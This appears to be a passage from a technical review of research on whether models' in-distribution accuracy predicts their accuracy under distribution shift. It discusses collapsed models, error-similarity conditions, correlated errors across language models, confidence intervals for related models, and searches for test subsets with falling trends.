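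Many of the models trained on embeddings "collapsed", giving the same answer for everyone. This happened with all four language models tested. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, about 62% of the models collapsed on both test sets. The accuracy of a model that always predicts a low income equals the share of people who have one, so all these models were at the same point in the plot. R² was much higher for the models trained on embeddings than for those trained on the original table, but the models that had not collapsed were far from forming a line.

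The pile of identical models affects the fit like a single point with a large weight. Suppose that 62% of the models are in the pile and the other 38% show no trend. If the pile is two standard deviations of the other models away from their average on both axes, R² for all the models together is about 0.5, whether the fitted line rises or falls.

The collapsed models also looked like some of the best under shift, because low incomes are more common in the Puerto Rico data. Mattioli and colleagues plotted macro F1, which weights both classes equally. This removed part of the illusion, but a misleading correlation remained. It is safer to check how often each model predicts each class before fitting a line.

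### When similar errors produce a real line

Collapsed models make identical errors. A weaker kind of similarity can explain a real line, according to Mania and Sra. They consider pairs of models and ask how often the less accurate one is right where the more accurate one is wrong. Their condition is that, for every pair with $\mathrm{acc}_i \le \mathrm{acc}_j$,

$$P(f_i \text{ is right and } f_j \text{ is wrong}) \le \zeta$$

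for some small $\zeta$. Among the 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 0.09 for every pair and below 0.05 for 76% of pairs.

If $\zeta$ is zero, each model correctly classifies every image that the weaker models do. Suppose three such models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second model correctly classifies a group of images that the first does not, which makes up 10% of the ID test set, and the third adds another group of the same size. These two groups may make up different shares of the shifted test set. If both shares change by the same factor, the three OOD accuracies lie exactly on a line. If the shares become 12% and 8%, the middle model is two percentage points above the line through the other two.

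A second condition therefore limits how much the bands can change. Let $A$ be any outcome for three models in which some are right and some are wrong, such as "only the third model is right". If $P$ is its probability on the ID set and $Q$ its probability on the OOD set, the condition is

$$(1-\delta_1)P(A) - \nu_1 \le Q(A) \le (1+\delta_2)P(A) + \nu_2.$$

For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra checked all 274,560 such outcomes among the 66 models. The condition held when they let each probability fall by up to 31% ($\delta_1$) plus 0.5 percentage points ($\nu_1$), or rise by up to 38% ($\delta_2$) plus 0.8 percentage points ($\nu_2$).

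With these values and $\zeta=0$, the 70% model can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. With $\zeta=0.05$, the limit is 8.4 points. Moving the line towards the middle model halves both limits. The real models are much closer to their probit line than these limits require, so the theory explains why the points stay in a band but not why the band is so narrow.

Neither condition is enough alone to put the models on a line. In one example from Mania and Sra, the two distributions are as close as ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the three models make errors independently. Their OOD accuracies are 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16.3 points below the line through the other two. In another example, three models with the same ID accuracies as the first three each get everything right that the weaker ones do on both test sets, but the distributions are far apart.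 The OOD accuracies are 50%, 90% and 90%, so the middle model is 20 points above the line.

This explanation involves both the datasets and the models. The first condition concerns the models. The second concerns both, because it measures how close the datasets are only through the outcomes of the chosen models. Two datasets can therefore be close for a set of ResNets and far apart once a researcher adds CLIP. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP was above the ImageNet line because its errors were unlike those of earlier models. They left open whether the earlier models were similar because of their training data, their design or something else.

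### How similar are the errors?

The first evidence came from research on why years of reusing the same test images had done so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 2,145 pairs of ImageNet models. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. Similarity was also high among the models from two large automatic searches on CIFAR-10, one over training settings and one over architectures.

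When models make similar errors, a plot of their accuracies also has less random scatter. If a test set includes unusually hard images, the accuracies of similar models fall together and their order changes little. For two equally accurate models tested on 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 points if they are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, and about 0.6 points if that share is 62%.

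Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) asked in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* whether such findings came from selection bias, since the best models had mostly learned from similar data with similar methods. They collected 82 models, compared them with a ResNet-50, and measured how often exactly one model in a pair was right. They mostly used models with ImageNet accuracies between 74% and 78% so that accuracy could not explain the differences.

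Models that differed only in their random initial weights had the most similar errors. Errors were less similar when models differed in training settings, and still less similar when they differed in architecture, then training objective, then dataset. A ResNet-50 had 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a zero-shot model trained on captioned images, had 75.5%. Combining them gave 83.4%. Compared with the ResNet-50, CLIP was better at recognising human-made things and worse at recognising nature.

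The order of these changes fits the evidence that training data separate the lines more than architecture does. However, the comparison included only two models that differed in training objective alone, and the most unusual models tended to differ in both objective and data. It also measured errors on ImageNet, so it tests the first of Mania and Sra's conditions but not whether the models fall off the line under distribution shift.

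Language models also make similar errors, even when they come from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
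| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and several good models will give the same "wrong" answer if the answer key is mistaken. Still, similarity depended on the models' origins. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, after accounting for accuracy and other factors, agreement was 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different architectures and companies.

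*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. An error here is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Part of this correlation is automatic, because all three models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two unrelated forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, so these figures are weaker evidence of a shared origin than those of Kim and colleagues.

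### A thousand models may not be a thousand observations

The usual formula for a confidence interval around a correlation assumes that the points are independent, but models trained on the same data, with the same code or from the same pretrained network often depart from the line in the same direction. Adding a second copy of one of these models to the plot therefore provides little new information.

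Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.90 among 100 models. If the models are independent, the standard method, Fisher's z-transformation, gives a 95% interval of 0.85 to 0.93. If they are really ten families of ten near-identical models, there are only about ten independent observations, and the interval widens to 0.62 to 0.98. Most cases fall between these extremes. Adding models also doesn't add test images, so an unusual set of OOD images can distort every point in the same way.

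To decide how many models were enough, Salaudeen and colleagues added models until one more changed the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy by less than 1%. This took 1,010 models for VLCS, a combination of four photograph collections, and 610 for Camelyon17. In total, they trained 4,200 models on VLCS and 944 on Camelyon17.

This rule shows when adding more models produced in the same way would barely change the estimate, but it does not show whether the models are varied. A thousand near-copies would easily satisfy the rule, yet a different set of architectures could give a different correlation. A stable estimate can also be imprecise. With 610 independent models and a correlation of 0.50, one more model would hardly change the estimate, but the 95% interval is 0.44 to 0.56.

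In their main experiment, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using some to search for OOD examples with a falling trend and others to measure the trend. Similar networks, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, could be in both groups, so they made a second check that kept whole architecture families apart. The falling trend became weaker, but their conclusions did not change. The random split had apparently made the effect look stronger than it was for unfamiliar architectures.

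### Better ways to fit and report the line

Fitting a separate line to each group of models with the same training data avoids the reversal in the pooled example. The two groups in that example would each have a slope of 1, with intercepts 1.2 apart. If the separate lines are nearly the same, as they were for models trained on six image collections and tested on ImageNet-V2, it is reasonable to fit one line to all the models. Models trained on mixtures of training sets need their own groups or a second ID axis.

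Researchers can compute confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples model families instead of single models. It repeatedly draws families at random with replacement, keeps all the models in each chosen family, and refits the line. The spread of the results gives the interval, which is usually wider than one that treats every model as independent. The interval is unreliable with only a handful of families. Refitting the line with each family left out in turn can show whether a single family is responsible for the trend.

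It can be hard to tell which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no public statement that the two were related. Grouping models by company would put these two in separate families, so researchers should also compare the models' errors.

R² is more informative when reported with the size of the residuals, the distances between the points and the line. On ImageNet-V2, the straight line that Mania and Sra fitted to raw accuracies had an R² of 0.988, but its largest error was 4.4 percentage points. Fitting the line on the probit scale raised R² by only 0.01, to 0.998, but reduced the largest error to 1.0 percentage point. For choosing among strong models, it also helps to report the typical error and the rank correlation within the candidates'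 range of ID accuracy.

Finally, researchers should set a rule for which models to include before they see the plot, and publish it. The rule should cover how to treat different seeds, checkpoints and near-copies, and whether to exclude models that give the same answer for every input. A minimum ID accuracy narrows the range and lowers R², but if the true relationship is a straight line, it does not change the expected slope. A minimum OOD accuracy makes a rising line look flatter than it is, because among models with low ID accuracy, it keeps only those that did unusually well under shift.

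## With the models held fixed, how much does the test set change the trend?

If the line comes from the datasets, changing the test images should change it even when the models stay the same. Miller and colleagues tested this on one collection of models trained on CIFAR-10 by adding two kinds of random noise of similar strength to the test images. Isotropic noise, which changes every pixel value independently and by the same typical amount, gave an R² of 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, meaning that its pixel values vary together in the same way, gave 0.93. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be light or dark together, so the matched noise looks more like smooth blotches than fine grain.

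Their Gaussian theory had predicted this difference. Suppose the training data scatter around the class centres with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the shift adds noise with covariance $N$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}})\sqrt{\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta+\theta^\top N\theta}}.$$

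If $N = c\,\Sigma$, the square root is $1/\sqrt{1+c}$ for every classifier, so all of them fall on one line. With isotropic noise, the square root depends on which directions in the data a classifier uses. For example, two classifiers could both have 90% ID accuracy while one uses a direction in which the data have variance 4 and the other a direction with variance 0.25. Isotropic noise with variance 1 lowers their accuracies to 87% and 72%. Noise with $N = \Sigma$, which doubles the variance in every direction, lowers both to 82%.

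### Searching a test set for a falling trend

Salaudeen and colleagues changed the test set by selecting examples from it, without altering any images. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and used a search method called OODSelect to find OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse.

The search starts from a table of results in which $z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A second set of numbers, $s_j$, records whether example $j$ is in the subset (1) or not (0). The accuracy of model $i$ on a subset of $S$ examples is then

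$$\mathrm{acc}_i^{s} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j s_j z_{ij}.$$

The goal is to find the $S$ examples for which this accuracy has the lowest correlation with ID accuracy across the models, with both on the probit scale. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\mathrm{acc}^{s}) + \lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

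where the second term penalises subsets of the wrong size. This method can miss the best subset, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that no falling subset exists. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and the last 20% to measure the final correlation.

The raw scale gives a simpler picture of what the search does. For each image $j$, let $b_j$ be the slope of the line that predicts $z_{ij}$ from a model's ID accuracy. A model's accuracy on a test set is the average of its results on the images, so the slope $a$ for a test set of $n$ images is the average of the image slopes:

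$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_j.$$

An image that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, has a slope of zero. To produce a falling trend, the search has to leave out enough of the images with large positive slopes.

On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs, the correlation was 0.89 for all 6,122 images from a new camera location and −0.77 for a selected 1,000. In another task, models were trained on four collections of chest X-rays to judge whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The main plot shows the correlation falling from 0.86 to −0.60 on 55,000 selected X-rays, but the detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for 50,000.

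The table uses the detailed results. For each OOD test set, it shows the largest subset tried that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and compares it with other subsets of the same size.

| OOD test set | All examples | Size of subset | Selected | Selected, rank correlation | Random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
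| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | 0.94 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | 0.90 | −0.22 |
| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

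Random subsets kept the rising trend, so the smaller number of examples does not explain the reversal. Difficulty doesn't explain most of it either. In small subsets of the most misclassified examples, nearly every model gets nearly every example wrong, and the correlation is close to zero. In larger subsets of these examples, it is usually positive. Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the images farthest from the ID images in CLIP's feature space, but the correlation was often positive there too.

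The paper concludes from the rank correlations that a few unusual models are not responsible for the falling trends. This is convincing for the X-rays and CivilComments. But on PACS and hospital 5 of Camelyon17, the rank correlation is positive where the ordinary correlation is negative, so those falling lines probably depend on a few models with extreme accuracies.

### How often would a deployed model meet such images?

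OODSelect chooses examples because they reverse the trend. Its results show that ordinary test sets contain such examples, but not how often a similar mix would occur in use. If a hospital's patients resembled a random sample of the OOD X-rays, models with higher ID accuracy would still tend to do better there. The average gain is real for anyone who faces the full mix, even though Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive correlation as often an artefact of combining different kinds of examples.

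A subset with a falling trend can also be much larger than the group of images on which better models do worse. Suppose that 20% of the images have a slope of −0.5, 60% have a slope of zero and 20% have a slope of 4.5. The slope for the whole test set is 0.8. Without the last group, the slope is about −0.13, so the remaining 80% of the test set has a falling trend even though better models do worse on only 20% of the images. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy falls, since it can be close to −1 even if the drop is only a point or two.

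Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on held-out models, which ruled out the explanation that the search had only exploited chance errors in particular training runs. The trend also held in their check with separate architecture families. But all the models for a given task were trained on the same ID data, and many started from publicly available pretrained weights, so they may share a weakness that models with other training data lack.

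The final test also used new models but the same images. To predict which future patients would be affected, a hospital would need a description of the selected X-rays that it could apply to new ones. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for common features in the selected images. On Terra Incognita, the search tended to select partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, and to leave out bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. The share of X-rays without any abnormality was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so a change in class balance does not explain the reversal. "Pleural Other", a category of less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set. The subset also differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices.

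These differences suggest that the selected X-rays are not an arbitrary collection. But with tens of thousands of images, even small differences can be statistically significant, and none of these differences shows what caused the models' errors. AI-generated descriptions were less helpful. The descriptions for PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, included "extreme weather conditions", and Salaudeen and colleagues judged the method unreliable.

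They also report that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, which they treat as evidence of coherence. But every search on a dataset used the same table of results, so some overlap is likely even if the images share no visible property.

### Images on which better models do worse

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, had already built a test set with a falling trend by studying one image at a time. For each image they calculated a profile $A(p)$, the probability that a model with overall accuracy $p$ classifies it correctly. They then measured how far the profile falls in total as overall accuracy improves:

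$$\int_0^1 \max\left(0,\,-\frac{dA}{dp}\right)dp.$$

The score is zero if the profile never falls. If it rises to 0.8, drops to 0.5 and rises again, the score is 0.3. A significant fraction of the images in standard datasets had scores above 0.1. One example is a picture labelled "Dalmatian" that also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, and it leads them to the wrong answer. Ambiguous or incorrect labels explain only some of the falling profiles.

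These profiles contradict Recht and colleagues' difficulty-and-skill model as an account of individual images. In that model, greater skill helps on every image, so no image could have a falling profile and no subset of images could have a falling trend. The model may still describe averages over whole test sets, but difficulty is not the only way images differ.

Kaplun and colleagues built their test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from the test images of CINIC-10. They removed probable labelling errors by keeping only images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, scored each image's profile and took the 100 highest-scoring images in each class.

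When CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 CINIC-10 images fell by about 20 points. It also fell for DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images. Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear rise on CINIC-10 as a whole, so the same source of images can produce either trend, depending on which images a researcher keeps. However, the fall occurs among networks well below the usual accuracy on CIFAR-10.

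The trend on CIFAR-10-Neg was rising for pretrained networks, both CLIP and the ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet. This comparison has two weaknesses. The fully fine-tuned CLIP model scores 100% by design, because its predictions were used to choose which images to keep, and CINIC-10 contains ImageNet images that the other networks may have been trained on. But pretraining also removed almost all the falling profiles among CIFAR-10's own test images, where neither problem applies. Whether better models do worse on an image therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the image.

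### Changing the mix of two groups

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, defined groups of images in advance instead of searching for them by the models' errors. In their main experiments, the training data contain 90% of one group (the majority) and 10% of another (the minority), while the OOD test set contains equal shares. In one dataset, for example, most of the cats are indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, and the minority group reverses this. If $M$ and $m$ are a model's accuracies on the majority and the minority, then

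$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = 0.9M+0.1m, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}} = 0.5M+0.5m.$$

Liang and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training length and other settings. When they plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points lay close to a curve, which they call a "moon shape". On the probit scale, the curve became a straight line for three of the datasets but stayed curved for the three with spurious features. Those three also had ranges in which minority accuracy consistently fell as majority accuracy rose.

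An invented example shows how the mix of groups affects the slope. Suppose the models lose half a point of accuracy on the minority for every point they gain on the majority. With the 90:10 mix, each point gained on the majority then raises ID accuracy by 0.85 points. The table shows the slope of OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on the raw scale for different OOD test sets.

| Minority share of the OOD test set | Slope |
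|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.29 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.24 |
| 100% | −0.59 |

Each model's accuracy on each group is the same in every row, so only the mix of groups changes the trend. When the groups have equal shares, the slope is still positive and hides the models' losses on the minority group.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues kept the test images fixed and changed the training data. Models had to sort birds, planes, horses and cars into things that fly and things that stay on land. The misleading feature was whether a picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, with 5,000 in each class, and always included 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. Only the strength of the link between class and feature varied, for example how many of the vehicles were planes. The trend on the test images was more curved when this link was stronger.

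Other differences between the models mattered less. The curve appeared in pretrained networks, in networks trained from scratch, and with several training methods designed for distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-Neg, by contrast, pretraining reversed the trend.

Spurious features also affect estimates made without labels. On datasets that had them, models agreed with one another more than their accuracy justified, so the agreement method overestimated OOD accuracy. Yu and colleagues found failures on such datasets, but not when they tested five prediction methods on one category of PACS at a time. In those tests, the average rank correlation between predicted and true performance ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across categories. Narrowing the test set to one group of images evidently does not by itself make performance unpredictable.

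### Slopes depend on models and images together

The slope for a test set is the average of its images' slopes $b_j$, each calculated from the results of a particular set of models. Changing the images changes which slopes are averaged, while changing the models can change every slope. Salaudeen and colleagues moved the correlation from 0.89 to −0.77 with the models fixed, which showed that the choice of images matters for those models. Their experiment could not show whether other models would have the same slopes on the same images.

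Salaudeen and colleagues' results for zero-shot vision-language models suggest that the selected subsets often would not reverse the trend for other models. On those subsets, the zero-shot models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated for every dataset reported, from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn that this does not show the models are robust to spurious features, because the ID and OOD examples may both be new to a zero-shot model, or may both have been in its training data.

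Other researchers have changed the trend while keeping the test images fixed, including Teney and colleagues on Camelyon17 and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues with pruned networks. For the pruned networks, the choice of training images reversed the trend on noisy images but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10.1, so how much the models affect the trend depends on the test set.
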